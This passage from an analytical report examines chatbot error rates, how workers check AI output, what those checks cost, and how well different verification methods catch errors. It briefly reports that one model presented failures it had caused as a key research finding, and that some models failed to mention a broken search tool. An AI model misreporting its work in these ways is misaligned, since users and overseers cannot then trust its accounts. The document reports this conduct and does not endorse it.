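Visual tasks produced 73% of the wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped less on visual tasks than on text tasks. A figure that a chatbot reads off a chart may therefore deserve less confidence than one it reads in a sentence. But the 73% depends on which tasks the researchers included, and they kept a starting prompt only if at least one of five existing models failed it at least once in four tries. The results show that leading models are inconsistent on some easy tasks, but they don't measure how often the models fail at easy tasks in general.

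Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, looked for the same inconsistency in answers to questions that the public might ask. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, its staff put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks, then marked by hand the repeated answers to 22 questions, on subjects including voter identification and support for asylum seekers. They judged whether the answers were accurate, current, consistent, and open about sources and uncertainty, and whether they served democratic debate.

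Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the central falsehood behind the more sensitive questions. Most of the recurring faults came from the lower half of the table of errors. Chatbots presented old information as current, or missed that a policy or figure had changed. Several gave one answer for the whole United Kingdom when the rules differ between its four nations. A reader in Scotland who received the English rule would find it confirmed on an official web page, because the rule does apply in England. The chatbots also attributed claims to sources unevenly, and in a handful of cases their answers on different occasions were clearly inconsistent.

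The study's 22 questions cover British public life, so it can't give an error rate for market research or contract work. It is useful because it shows which errors remain once the obvious falsehoods are gone. A test that marks short answers right or wrong would miss many of these errors, because "yes, you can claim this" may be right in one place and wrong in another.

### Whole answers and single claims

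An error rate also depends on whether testers count claims or whole answers. Aigazine's *GPT-5.2 slashes hallucinations* reports both rates for three OpenAI models, using figures from an OpenAI system card, a document that developers publish about a model's safety and testing. GPT-5.2 got 0.8% of its claims wrong, but 5.8% of its responses had at least one major error. The two figures are compatible because each response makes several claims, and a major error in any of them counts against the whole response. If all errors were independent and major, about seven claims per response would explain the difference.

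News summaries have produced some of the highest published error rates, partly for this reason. In a 2025 study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, AI assistants misrepresented news content in 45% of the cases evaluated, across several languages and regions, according to Voronoi, a data-graphics site. The error rate per claim could be much lower. If each answer made ten claims and the errors were independent, a rate of about 6% per claim would be enough to produce the 45% figure.

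The error rates of 17% to 33% that Magesh and colleagues found for legal research tools also apply to whole answers. They are now mainly of historical interest because the tools and the models behind them have since changed.

The strictest way to score a finished document is to give it no credit if it contains even one serious error, however good the rest is. Artificial Analysis does this for material hallucinations in its version of a legal test from Harvey, a company that sells AI to law firms. The test has 120 tasks in 24 areas of legal practice, and markers check every document against the sources supplied. This scoring method is closer to how a client would judge a memo than counting the percentage of correct sentences, but it gives a document with one serious error the same score as a document with ten.

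### OpenAI's changing figures

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, and changed the hallucination rates in its announcement twice in little more than a day. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) compares archived copies of the web page. The first copy listed 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. By late afternoon the figures were 2% and 9.4%. By the following evening they were back at 4.2% and 12.2%, as they are in the current version of the announcement, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

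A company spokesperson told Forlini that most such results vary by a few percentage points, depending on the exact version of the model, the software around it and the particular run. That explanation is reasonable, but a variation of a few points is about as large as the 4.2% itself. The comparison between the models is also unreliable, because Astra's rate was about a third of Sol's in the original figures and about a fifth in the temporary ones.

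The choice of test questions affects the rate even more. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test that uses ChatGPT conversations in which users had reported factual errors by earlier models. It measures how often a new model makes any error, and how often it repeats the one the user reported. OpenAI expects these rates to be much higher than in normal use because the conversations are unusually prone to error.

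The selection may also favor new models. If a test is made up of questions that one model got wrong, another model of equal ability will probably score better on it. Some of Astra's advantage could therefore come from the selection, if many of the reported errors were made by Sol or its close relatives. How much is hard to tell, because OpenAI has published so little about the test. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, told Forlini that the system card doesn't even give the number of test items. The announcement also reports each model's best score at any level of reasoning effort, which may not be the level that an office worker uses.

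OpenAI's 4.2% and GPT-6.2 Astra's 59% on AA-Omniscience don't show whether the newer model is better or worse, because they measure shares of different things. The 4.2% is a share of responses to questions from ChatGPT users, while the 59% is a share of only those difficult questions that the model failed to answer correctly.

### What has improved

Models answer more questions correctly than they did a year ago, and some are much better at declining to answer when they would otherwise guess wrongly. On the first version of AA-Omniscience, the best net score rose from 4.8 in November 2025 to 44 in the fall of 2026. Some companies' models improved by giving more correct answers, others by making fewer wrong guesses.

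GPT-5 gave wrong answers to 49% of the questions in 2025, and Fable 5.1 to 24% in 2026. Nearly all of that drop came from Fable 5.1 answering more questions correctly. If it had guessed as readily as GPT-5 when it lacked the answer, it would still have got only 27% wrong. Google's wrong answers fell from about 40% with Gemini 3 Pro Preview to 5% with Gemini 4 Carbon, mainly because the newer model usually declined to respond when it lacked the answer. Its accuracy was only slightly higher, at 59% compared with 54%. The two Gemini models took different versions of the test, but the revision is unlikely to explain so large a drop in wrong answers.

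OpenAI reports a related improvement in admitting failure. Its researchers gave models tasks that normally need a web search, but with a broken search tool. At the highest reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention the fault ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. A user who believes that the chatbot has searched will probably trust its answer more.

Chatbots have improved less consistently at avoiding omissions. GPT-6.2 Sol scored 14 points lower than its predecessor on a test of questions about software code, and Artificial Analysis attributes the drop to answers that more often left out key facts. The model improved on Artificial Analysis's overall index of capabilities, so a buyer who looked only at that index would have missed the decline.

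### The rate for a particular job

The share of a chatbot's statements that are wrong, p in the earlier formula, depends heavily on the work. Suppose, using invented rates, that a chatbot gets 1% of statements wrong when it summarizes documents the analyst has supplied and 20% wrong when it recalls obscure figures from memory. A memo with 30 statements of the first kind and ten of the second will have 2.3 errors on average, or about 6% of its statements. A memo with ten of the first kind and 30 of the second will have 6.1, or about 15%. No single published error rate for the chatbot would fit both memos.

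Published rates also cover some kinds of error much better than others. Answers to short factual questions are easy to mark because a program can compare each one with a key. To count dropped conditions or omissions, someone has to read the source and decide what mattered. A changed meaning in a rewritten memo is even harder to detect, since only the writer may know what the first draft was meant to say. A low published rate may therefore leave out the errors that matter most in a given job.

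A firm can estimate its own error rate by checking a random sample of statements from its documents against their sources. If two out of 50 statements are wrong, the estimate is 4%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5% to 14%. Narrowing the interval to roughly two percentage points either side of the estimate would take about 370 statements. The firm would also have to repeat the check whenever the supplier replaced the model or staff began using it for a different kind of work.

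## When workers check, why they skip it and what it costs

A firm needs to know how often its staff check the chatbot's answers, as well as how often the chatbot is wrong. In the earlier formula, c is the share of wrong statements that the user checks. Most of the evidence from ordinary work comes from surveys, which can't measure c directly because people can say roughly how often they check, but not how often they checked the statements that turned out to be wrong.

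### What checking looks like at work

*The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of what people do with a chatbot's answers. Six of its seven authors work at Microsoft, which sells the chatbot Copilot. The researchers surveyed 319 knowledge workers who used generative AI at work at least once a week, and asked each to describe three real tasks. They had 936 examples after discarding vague and duplicate answers. The worker was creating something in 374 of these, finding or working with information in 303, and getting advice in 259. Participants said they had thought critically in 555 of the 936 examples, or 59%.

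Critical thinking here covers more than verification. Some participants considered setting a goal, rewording a request or toning down a draft to be critical thinking. The researchers counted how many people described each habit in their written answers. Four of the habits involve inspecting the chatbot's output.

| Habit | Participants, out of 319 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Applying objective criteria | 125 (39%) | Running code that the chatbot wrote to see whether it works |
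| Cross-referencing outside sources | 114 (36%) | A nurse compared a leaflet on diabetes with her hospital's guidelines |
| Judging by subjective standards | 77 (24%) | A social care worker asked whether the advice would work on a real budget |
| Opening the cited sources | 23 (7%) | A job seeker looked on company websites for the posts the chatbot had listed |

One person could describe several habits, so the counts overlap. They probably also understate how common each habit is, because participants wrote down what came to mind rather than working through a list.

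An analyst can apply the objective and subjective standards without verifying anything. The paragraph about freezers may cover all four topics the analyst asked for, at the right length and in a suitable tone, and still give the wrong growth rate. Cross-referencing is closer to verification, but the 114 people used very different references, including official manuals, web searches, their own knowledge and other chatbots. Far fewer opened cited sources, perhaps because many of the answers didn't cite any.

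Lee and colleagues also asked participants to rate, from one to five, their confidence in the AI's ability to do each task and in their own. Each extra point of confidence in the AI was associated with half the odds that a participant reported thinking critically. If the chance started at 59%, one more point would lower it to about 42%, and two more to about 27%. Each extra point of self-confidence was associated with about 30% higher odds, and each extra point of confidence in evaluating the answer with about 36% higher odds. The type of task made no clear difference, and neither did a participant's general trust in AI once the researchers had accounted for confidence in the particular task.

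These are correlations, and some of the confidence in chatbots may be justified. A person who trusts a chatbot to fix the grammar of an email has less to check than one who asks it for market data. The result for self-confidence is more worrying for employers, because people often use chatbots for subjects they don't know well. If the pattern holds there, they check least on the subjects where they would have the most trouble noticing an error by reading.

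### How often people say they check

Other surveys asked how often people check, but not about particular tasks. Google and the Ad Council, an American nonprofit that makes public service advertising, ran one in May 2025 (reported in Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026, *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*). The survey covered 1,503 US adults, of whom 890 gave usable answers on checking. Many of them used AI only outside work.

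*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, including workers who use AI. The University of Melbourne and the accounting and consulting firm KPMG funded the study, and the university's researchers ran it independently. Two other polls come from companies with something to sell or promote. CPA Practice Advisor's *AI Slop Survey* (2026) reports a poll by Resume Now, which offers an AI résumé builder. Allwork.Space's *86% of U.S. Engineers Use AI, But Only 6% Fully Trust It* (2026) reports one by Omni Calculator, which runs a website of calculators.

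| Report | Who answered | Who sponsored it | Answers about checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kelley and colleagues | 890 US adults | Google and the Ad Council | 75% check at least sometimes; 24% rarely or never |
| Gillespie and colleagues | Workers who use AI, in 47 countries | KPMG and the University of Melbourne | 66% have relied on output without evaluating it |
| CPA Practice Advisor | Employed US adults, from a sample of 1,012 | Resume Now | 40% review output every time, 25% most of the time, 17% only when something seems off; 18% usually trust it as it is |
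| Allwork.Space | More than 400 engineers and engineering students | Omni Calculator | Nearly nine in ten verify output before relying on it |

The 66% and 75% figures can both be true of the same people. Gillespie and colleagues counted anyone who had ever relied on an answer without evaluating it, including the 24% who said they did so rarely and the 42% who did so at least sometimes. In the same survey, about half of workers said they engage critically with AI most of the time or always, for example by verifying its accuracy. Someone who checks nine answers in ten would belong to both that half and the 66%.

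The form of the question matters too. When Kelley and colleagues let people answer in their own words, only 13% said they always check, while 40% picked "every time" from Resume Now's list of options. The two groups differ in other ways, but it is easier to tick the most conscientious option than to volunteer it. "Review" is also vague and may mean only rereading.

Only 40% of Resume Now's sample had used AI tools for work, so the answers on reviewing either come from about 400 people or include people describing what they imagine they would do. *Workplace Trust in AI* (O'Bannon, 2026), which reports another poll the company published in August 2026, found that 97% of workers said they turn to their own judgment or to colleagues and managers before AI. That is hard to reconcile with the 18% who usually trust the output as it is, unless people took the newer question to be about how they like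 to make decisions in general.

All these figures may overstate checking, because people know they are supposed to do it. Gillespie and colleagues warn that their survey, though anonymous, may still undercount careless use for this reason. Lee and colleagues showed participants examples of critical thinking, including verifying the accuracy of code, before asking whether they had done any. The examples made the question clearer, but also made the desirable answer obvious.

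Self-reports can still help to tell careful users from careless ones. Lau, Low and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use*, developed a questionnaire about people's habits with AI and then gave some participants a fact-checking task with a chatbot. People with higher questionnaire scores verified in more ways and more often, and judged more accurately what was true. Self-reports are much less useful for estimating how much checking gets done, because the ranking would be the same if everybody exaggerated equally.

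### Waiting for an answer to look wrong

In the survey by Kelley and colleagues, 11% of those who answered said they check when a result looks suspicious or absurd, or contradicts what they already know. In Resume Now's poll, 17% review output only when something seems off. Waiting for such signs is a natural way to save time, and it works well for implausible answers, such as one that puts the market for supermarket freezers at €2 trillion.

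Checking only what looks odd works badly for chatbot errors that look normal. Suppose a document contains ten wrong statements and three of them look odd. The user will check only those three, so c is 30%, and seven errors will remain even if every check succeeds. Kelley and colleagues make the same point about output that contains only errors the user can't easily spot, where suspicion never prompts a check.

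Whether workers suspect an error also depends on how well they know the subject. Someone new to the freezer market is more likely than an experienced analyst to need the chatbot's answer, and less likely to doubt it.

Colleagues who review the work later will have the same difficulty. Once the analyst has removed everything that looked strange, the remaining errors look normal, and a manager who also waits for something to look strange will find few of them. A rule such as "open the source for every figure" doesn't depend on anyone noticing something strange, but it takes more time, and lack of time is one of the main reasons people give for not checking.

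### Reasons for skipping a check

Lee and colleagues asked participants why they hadn't thought critically about a task, or what had made that difficult. The most common reason for not scrutinizing an answer was trust in the AI and reliance on it, which 83 participants mentioned. Another 58 said the answer was hard to inspect, often because they didn't know enough about the subject. The task seemed trivial to 55 participants, and 44 lacked time.

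Workers lack time to check partly because of how employers measure their work. One sales representative, who risked losing the job if they missed a daily quota, used AI to save time. Checking the output uses up some of the time saved. A respondent to Kelley and colleagues wrote: "I'm using AI to be quick and that's an extra step." Eleven of Lee and colleagues' participants left the checking to somebody else. One wrote marketing pages with ChatGPT and relied on another part of the team to verify them. This is reasonable if the people verifying the pages know they are the only check, but the facts go unchecked if they assume the writer has already looked them up.

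Skipping checks on unimportant work, such as the social media posts and summaries of meeting minutes that participants mentioned, also makes sense up to a point. But the work can become important after someone decides not to check it. A summary that nobody expected to read may become the only record of what a meeting agreed, and someone may copy a figure from a list of rough ideas into a client's memo. Lee and colleagues worry that people who practice critical thinking only on important tasks may lose the skill.

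Trust often grows from earlier good answers. One of Kelley and colleagues' respondents checked at first and stopped after using AI for a long time. People learn to trust a colleague in the same way, but it takes many answers to estimate the error rate of a tool that is usually right. A tool that is wrong 2% of the time will still get 20 answers in a row right about two times in three, and one that is wrong 5% of the time will do so more than one time in three. At the 95% confidence level, a user who has checked 20 answers and found them all correct can rule out only error rates above about 14%.

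Many users haven't checked the 20 answers. Some that seemed good may have been wrong, and an error that nobody notices adds to the user's trust in the tool just as a correct answer does. Other people trust chatbots because they misunderstand how the tools work. One respondent never doubted the answers "because it has access to the entire internet".

Lack of knowledge is harder to fix than lack of time. A person who can't read Polish can spend an hour on a Polish translation without finding a wrong word, and must then pay someone to check it or trust the chatbot. Users who spot a fault can't always get it fixed. In Lee and colleagues' survey, 72 participants described trouble improving an answer even when they could see its limitations. One programmer asked for a different fix and kept getting the same wrong one.

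The evidence on whether training helps is mixed. In the survey by Gillespie and colleagues, 53% of workers with AI training regularly engaged critically with AI, compared with 40% of those without. But 63% of trained workers also reported careless or inappropriate use, compared with 46% of those without training. Such use includes breaking company rules as well as failing to evaluate answers. Trained workers use AI more, but the difference remained after the researchers accounted for frequency of use. They suggest that people who feel knowledgeable may trust the tools too much or feel entitled to make their own rules.

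### Sorting work by stakes and ease of checking

Workers don't have time to check everything a chatbot tells them, so they need a way to decide what to check. In *Beware of Botshit*, Hannigan, McCarthy and Spicer (2024) suggest considering how much the truth of the chatbot's answer matters for the task and how easy the answer is to verify. "Botshit" is their word for false chatbot content that a person uses uncritically, such as a hallucination that an analyst copies into a memo without checking it.

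The two questions give four ways of working with a chatbot, each with its own main risk.

| | Easy to verify | Hard to verify |
|---|---|---|
| **Truth is crucial** | Automated work, such as pre-approving bank loans. Routine may dull the checker's attention. | Authenticated work, such as planning an investment in an unfamiliar industry. The user may trust the answers too much or too little. |
| **Truth matters less** | Autonomous work, such as answering routine customer inquiries. The user may not understand the tool's limits. | Augmented work, such as brainstorming. The user may overlook both the dangers of the tool and its good ideas. |

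Hannigan and colleagues recommend a different precaution for each. People who approve loans with a chatbot's help should occasionally do some of the work by hand, even when they don't need to, so that they stay alert. People planning an investment should record how often the chatbot's answers turned out to be right and adjust their trust accordingly. That record would be much better evidence than the impression left by 20 answers that looked good.

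Hannigan and colleagues call something "hard to verify" when the evidence for it is scattered, expensive or missing. Anyone can check the meaning of a word in a dictionary in seconds. Competitor analysis and consumer trends are much harder to check, because someone has to find several reliable sources and compare them. A forecast of what the accounting profession will look like in ten years can't be verified today.

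The framework is useful mainly because it separates the stakes of an error from the difficulty of checking for it. People tend to skip difficult checks, but a difficult check may be the one that matters most. Hannigan and colleagues derived the framework from research on managing risk and illustrated it with examples. They didn't test whether workers who use it let fewer errors through.

The framework also sorts whole tasks, while most documents contain statements of several kinds. In the analyst's memo, the name of the leading supplier is easy to verify and the growth rate is not. A wrong growth rate could ruin the client's investment, while a slightly wrong founding date for the supplier would at most embarrass the firm. Placing each statement in the table separately makes more sense. Even then, the framework leaves out how likely the statement is to be wrong, which a worker needs to know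 to decide whether a check is worth the time.

### When a check pays

A check is worthwhile if the loss it can be expected to prevent is greater than its cost:

chance of an error × chance that the check catches it × loss if the error gets out > cost of the check

Suppose checking a chatbot's statement takes four minutes of an employee's time at $60 an hour, or $4. The statement has a 2% chance of being wrong, the check catches 80% of errors, and an uncaught error costs $500. The expected saving is 0.02 × 0.80 × $500 = $8, twice the cost of the check.

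The same check would break even if the chance of error fell to 1%, or if the loss fell to $250. It would also break even if it caught only 40% of errors, so a fairly poor check can still be worthwhile. The time needed to correct an error hardly affects the result, because errors are rare. Spending ten minutes on each correction would reduce the expected saving by only 16 cents.

An employee who expects to bear only $100 of the $500 loss, through embarrassment or a worse review, has an expected saving of $1.60 from the check, which still takes four minutes of their day. A worker with a quota can therefore sensibly skip a check that would benefit the firm, and telling that worker to be more careful changes neither the saving nor the time the check takes.

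The time spent on checks also adds up. Suppose a chatbot saves an analyst 60 minutes in drafting a memo with 20 factual statements. If each statement takes two minutes to check, checking takes 40 minutes and the real saving is 20. Either 30 statements or three minutes per check would eliminate the saving. Several figures from the same table take less time to check than figures from different reports, while a figure without a source may take far longer than two minutes.

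Checking cuts the time saved from an hour to 20 minutes, which may tempt an analyst to check nothing, but the comparison has to include errors as well as time. The next table keeps the 2% error rate, the 80% chance of catching an error and the $500 loss, and assumes that an analyst who writes the memo without a chatbot gets 0.5% of statements wrong.

| Way of working | Value of time saved | Expected loss from errors | Net result |
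|---|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | $0 | $50 | −$50 |
| Chatbot, nothing checked | $60 | $200 | −$140 |
| Chatbot, all 20 statements checked | $20 | $40 | −$20 |

Checking everything gives the best result, although it uses up two-thirds of the time saved. Using the chatbot without checking is worse than not using it. This ranking depends on the assumptions. If the analyst made almost no errors when working alone, not using the chatbot would be best.

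Checking only some statements can be better when errors are less costly. Suppose five of the 20 are figures or citations with a 5% chance of being wrong, and the other 15 have a 1% chance, so the average is still 2%. Checking only the five takes ten minutes, and they contain about 63% of the expected errors. If each error loses the firm $200, checking the five leaves it $10 ahead, compared with $4 ahead for checking everything and $20 behind for checking nothing. If each error loses $500, checking all 20 is better.

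### How long people spend correcting answers

The two minutes per statement is an assumption, and surveys offer little to replace it. They do suggest that chatbots move work from gathering information to checking it. Lee and colleagues asked participants whether they thought AI had changed the effort that different kinds of thinking take, but did not time the work. For recalling facts, participants reported less effort in 72% of the examples where the question applied and more effort in 4%. For evaluating and quality checking, they reported less in 55% and more in 16%.

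Half of the 2,037 US workers in a 2026 poll had at some point spent longer getting AI to do a task than the task would have taken by hand, according to *Workers are lying less about AI—but they've developed a worse habit* (Lichtenberg, 2026). This figure has the same weakness as the 66% who had relied on an answer without evaluating it, because a single occasion is enough to count. Only 24.6% said that AI works on the first try. WalkMe, which commissioned the poll, sells software meant to help employees use such tools.

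The research group Epoch AI surveyed workers about tasks, which is more informative. In its *One in five workers delegate work to AI*, about one in six AI-assisted tasks took longer than before. Of the tasks AI helped with in part, 37% took less time, compared with 53% of those where it did most or all of the work. The survey doesn't separate time spent checking from time spent rewording requests or waiting, and it doesn't show whether the people who saved time had checked the results.

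The most widely quoted estimate of how faulty work affects the people who receive it comes from a survey by Stanford researchers and BetterUp, a company that sells coaching to employers. *AI ‘workslop’ is creating unnecessary extra work* (Lockey and Gillespie, 2025) reports that 40% of US workers had received "workslop" in one month, meaning AI-generated content that looks good but has too little substance to be useful. Each case took the recipient almost two hours to resolve, and the researchers put the cost to a company with 10,000 employees at $9 million a year.

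That is $900 per employee per year, or about $190 a month for each of the 40% who received any. At $60 an hour, $190 covers about three hours, or one and a half cases at two hours each. The total therefore depends on how accurately people remembered the time each case took. If each case really took one hour, the cost would fall by half. Recipients also had to guess whether AI had produced the work, and much of what annoyed them may have been vague or padded rather than false. The estimate doesn't subtract the time senders saved, or the time colleagues would have spent repairing bad work written by hand.

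Senior staff seem to correct more of the work done with AI. *AI in the Workplace Statistics for 2026* (Founder Reports, 2026) describes a commercial publisher's survey of 2,078 US workers. In it, 63% of top executives and vice presidents had cleaned up work that relied on AI, compared with 38% of employees who manage nobody. Senior people read more of other people's work, so they have more chances to find faults in it. Top executives were also only 3% of the sample, or about 60 people.

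Even if the two-hour estimate is right, the repair time a colleague would save is rarely enough by itself to justify careful checking. At $60 an hour, two hours of repair cost $120 and a four-minute check costs $4. If the chance of an error is 2% and the check has an 80% chance of catching it, the check saves an expected $1.92 of repair time. It would be worth doing if the chance of an error were 5%, or if the error might reach a client.

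## What each way of checking catches and misses

The earlier calculations of when a check is worthwhile used 80% for d, the share of errors that a check exposes. In practice, d depends on how the user checks and what kind of error the answer contains. Searching for a title will usually expose a fabricated citation, but it can't show that a percentage is wrong.

### One paragraph with five errors

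Suppose the client is interested in a particular freezer maker, an invented company called Frostholm. The analyst asks a chatbot about it and gets this paragraph:

> According to its annual report, Frostholm sold 42,000 freezers in 2025, up 17% from 35,000 in 2024, and its new cabinets use 30% less electricity than older ones. Chief executive Karin Dahl plans to open a second factory, according to a trade magazine. Supermarkets keep a freezer for nine years on average, according to a 2024 study by the Nordic Retail Institute. The trade association's market survey shows that customers lease a quarter of all new freezers.

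Each sentence has one error. The sales figures are right, but an increase from 35,000 to 42,000 is 20%. The chatbot divided the difference by the wrong year's sales. The annual report claims the 30% saving only for cabinets with doors. Dahl left the company in the spring, after the magazine article appeared. The institute never published a study of how long freezers last. The market survey exists, but the chatbot's figure of a quarter is for drinks coolers, and the figure for freezers is 12%.

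The table shows which errors the analyst would find by using each method alone on the whole paragraph. "Maybe" means the result depends on luck, or on the person or program doing the checking.

| Method | Wrong calculation | Dropped condition | Outdated fact | Fabricated citation | Unsupported citation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirming that each source exists | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Reading the cited passages | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
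| Searching independently | Maybe | Maybe | Yes | Maybe | Maybe |
| Recalculating | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Asking the same chatbot again | Maybe | Maybe | No | Maybe | Maybe |
| Asking a second model | Maybe | Maybe | Maybe | Maybe | Maybe |
| Challenging the chatbot | Maybe | Maybe | Maybe | Maybe | Maybe |
| Running a citation-checking program | No | Maybe | No | Yes | Maybe |
| Asking an expert | Maybe | Maybe | Yes | Maybe | Maybe |

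The analyst can find all five errors by opening every source, redoing the percentage and searching for recent news about the chief executive. No single method is sure to find them all, and even together these checks could miss something the chatbot left out, such as a recall of Frostholm's compressors.

### Confirming that a source exists

The analyst copies the title into a search engine or library catalog, then compares the author, publisher and year with the citation. Clicking the chatbot's link isn't enough, because the link may lead to a different page. The check usually takes less than a minute.

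Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026), in *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, watched 16 academic researchers use chatbots for half an hour each on tasks from their own work. Most used ChatGPT with GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since replaced. One researcher, working in a new field, asked three times for sources. The chatbot supplied fabricated references in a proper academic format and repeated the same two links, which were only partly relevant. The researcher could not find a reference on the linked page or in Google Scholar, an index of academic publications. Visani Scozzi and colleagues count this as a failed strategy because it produced no usable source, but looking for the reference did expose the fabrication.

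Many false citations refer to real sources, so checking that a source exists won't catch them. Damien Charlotin keeps a database of court rulings on false AI-generated material in legal documents, and sorts the material into fabricated, falsely quoted and misrepresented. Of the 50 newest rulings in the database on May 30, 2026, 36 involved a false quotation or a misrepresented source, and six of those 36 had nothing listed as fabricated. Checking only that each case existed would have missed at least part of the problem in all 36 rulings, and all of it in those six.

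Searching for a cited title can also raise false alarms, because search engines don't index every market report sold to subscribers. A missing title is a reason to look further, but it doesn't prove that the chatbot invented the report.

### Reading the cited passage

Reading the cited passages exposes three of Frostholm's five errors, more than any other method is sure to expose. The analyst has to find each passage and check whether it covers the same product, place, period and unit as the chatbot's claim. The condition on the 30% saving might be in the next sentence or a footnote, so the analyst has to read those too.

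Searching the document for a phrase is quicker than reading it, but the search can fail if the chatbot has changed the wording. Visani Scozzi and colleagues observed a researcher who searched a paper for "mind perception theory" and found nothing, then removed the last word and found the passage. Other researchers' searches failed because the chatbot had rephrased the idea or because they couldn't remember the exact wording. A successful search can also mislead. An analyst who searches the market survey for "25%" will land on the row for drinks coolers and may not read the label.

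Quotations need a word-for-word comparison. The researcher who looked for "mind perception theory" also checked a quotation and found its two halves in separate sentences of the same paragraph, but accepted it as correct and did not check the next two quotations. Readers take quotation marks to mean the words appeared together, so by the definition used here this was an altered quotation.

Another researcher used Consensus, a search service for academic papers, which had wrongly labeled a paper a systematic review. The researcher believed the label and discarded the paper. Checking a page about a source can miss errors that reading the source could reveal.

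Even a careful reader will miss that Dahl is no longer chief executive, because the magazine article gives Dahl's name. The article could also have been wrong when it was published, in which case the chatbot would have accurately reported a false claim.

### The article, three passages or an AI explanation

Opening every source takes time, so some products show the user a few extracts or an AI-written explanation instead. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at Australia's national science agency, tested how this affects error detection. They recruited 162 members of the American public online and randomly divided them into three groups of 54. Everyone judged answers that an AI system had extracted from three popular science articles about threatened animals. The five answers for each article covered the location of the study, the technology used, the threats to the animal, the main finding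 and the recommended actions.

The AI system, which used the freely downloadable model GPT-OSS-20B, got every answer right. The researchers therefore asked the same model for "plausible but incorrect answers" and swapped in enough of them to make 30% of the answers wrong on average. One wrong answer gave Alberta as the location of a study done in Scotland.

One group could open the full article. Another saw the three paragraphs that a standard search formula ranked as the closest match to the answer's wording. The last group read an AI model's explanation of why the answer was or wasn't correct. People in the last two groups couldn't open the article.

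| Evidence shown | Seconds per correct judgment | Overall accuracy | Answers accepted | Wrong answers caught (reconstruction) | Right answers rejected (reconstruction) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 85.7% | 71.5% | 74% | 9% |
| Three passages | 33.0 | 83.1% | 64.7% | 81% | 16% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 | 80.8% | 86.5% | 40% | 2% |

The last two columns are estimates calculated from the published averages, assuming that exactly 30% of each group's answers were wrong. Overall accuracy is the right answers that people accepted plus the wrong ones they rejected. The acceptance rate is all the answers they accepted, right or wrong. Subtracting the acceptance rate from accuracy therefore gives the wrong answers they rejected minus the wrong answers they accepted. In the full-article group, this difference is 85.7 − 71.5 = 14.2 percentage points. Wrong answers make up 30 points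 in total, so the ones people rejected make up (30 + 14.2) ÷ 2 = 22.1 points, or about 74% of all wrong answers.

Overall accuracy understates this gap because it includes right answers that people accepted, and most answers were right. Someone who accepted everything would score 70%. Per 100 answers, people with the full article accepted about eight wrong answers and rejected six right ones, for 14 mistakes. People with the AI explanation accepted 18 wrong answers and rejected one right one, for 19 mistakes. The difference in overall accuracy was not statistically significant, but the difference in catching wrong answers was.

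Overall accuracy is even more misleading when errors are rarer. If only 5% of the answers had been wrong, and people had caught wrong answers and rejected correct ones at the same rates, overall accuracy would have been about 95% with the AI explanation and 90% with the full article. A manager comparing those scores would choose the explanation, although its users missed more than twice as many errors.

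The passage group caught the most wrong answers but also rejected right answers most often, about one time in six. Irons and colleagues suggest that people may have preferred to reject an answer when the three paragraphs didn't contain enough to confirm it. At work, an analyst who doubts a correct answer would lose only a minute by opening the full report to check it, but would lose a correct fact if they deleted the sentence instead.

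For short answers, such as a location, the three groups were about equally accurate. For lists and summaries, people with the full article were more accurate than people with the AI explanation, who accepted more answers than either of the other groups. This comparison was exploratory, so it needs repeating. The result fits the Frostholm paragraph, where three passages might easily be enough to check the sales figures but omit the condition on the energy saving.

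The AI explanation was not a very independent check. Participants were told that "a different AI" would assess each answer, but the same model generated both the answers and the explanations, and it was prompted to justify the answers. Some explanations still gave reasons why a wrong answer was wrong, and the researchers left those in. A different model prompted to look for errors might have done better.

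The participants weren't professionals, and errors in real work may be subtler than placing Scotland in Canada. But the researchers discarded results from people who had hardly opened the evidence, so the reconstructed detection rates come close to measuring d. People who had the whole article still missed about a quarter of the errors, which is a reason not to assume that a check catches 80% of them.

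### Searching independently and recalculating

An independent search starts from the question and leaves out the chatbot's answer. Searching for "Frostholm chief executive" should find Dahl's successor, while searching for "Karin Dahl Frostholm" may bring up old articles that seem to confirm the chatbot's error. The analyst then looks for the newest reliable page, ideally from the company itself, and counts websites that copied the same press release as one source.

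Searching is the best way to catch outdated facts, and the only method apart from asking an expert that has a good chance of exposing an omission. It works less well for obscure figures. If the trade association's survey is the only source on leasing, the search will lead the analyst back to the survey, which they will have to read.

Recalculating means redoing the arithmetic from the original numbers, in a spreadsheet or by hand. For Frostholm, 42,000 ÷ 35,000 = 1.2, so sales rose by 20%. A researcher in the study by Visani Scozzi and colleagues asked ChatGPT for a worked example of a formula, then ran the numbers in a programming environment because they did not trust ChatGPT's calculations. Running longer code on a small case with a known answer tests more than checking that it runs without an error message.

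Running code exposes a wrong operation but not a badly designed analysis. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out on other models. Astra set the limit on output length too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer, and then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Rerunning the code with the same limit would have produced similar failures. To find the mistake, someone had to ask why so many runs had returned nothing.

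### Asking the question again

To check an answer by repetition, the analyst asks the same question in a new chat without mentioning the first answer. In the old chat, the software would include the earlier answer in the prompt, making the model more likely to repeat it.

Repetition works on guesses. If a model never learned how long supermarkets keep their freezers, it may write nine years in one chat, 12 in another and seven in a third. In 2024, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at the University of Oxford turned this idea into a score called semantic entropy. Software puts the same question to a model several times, then uses a language model to group the answers that mean the same thing, so "nine years" and "about 9 years" count as one answer. With p as the share of answers in each group, the score is:

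semantic entropy = −Σ p log₂ p

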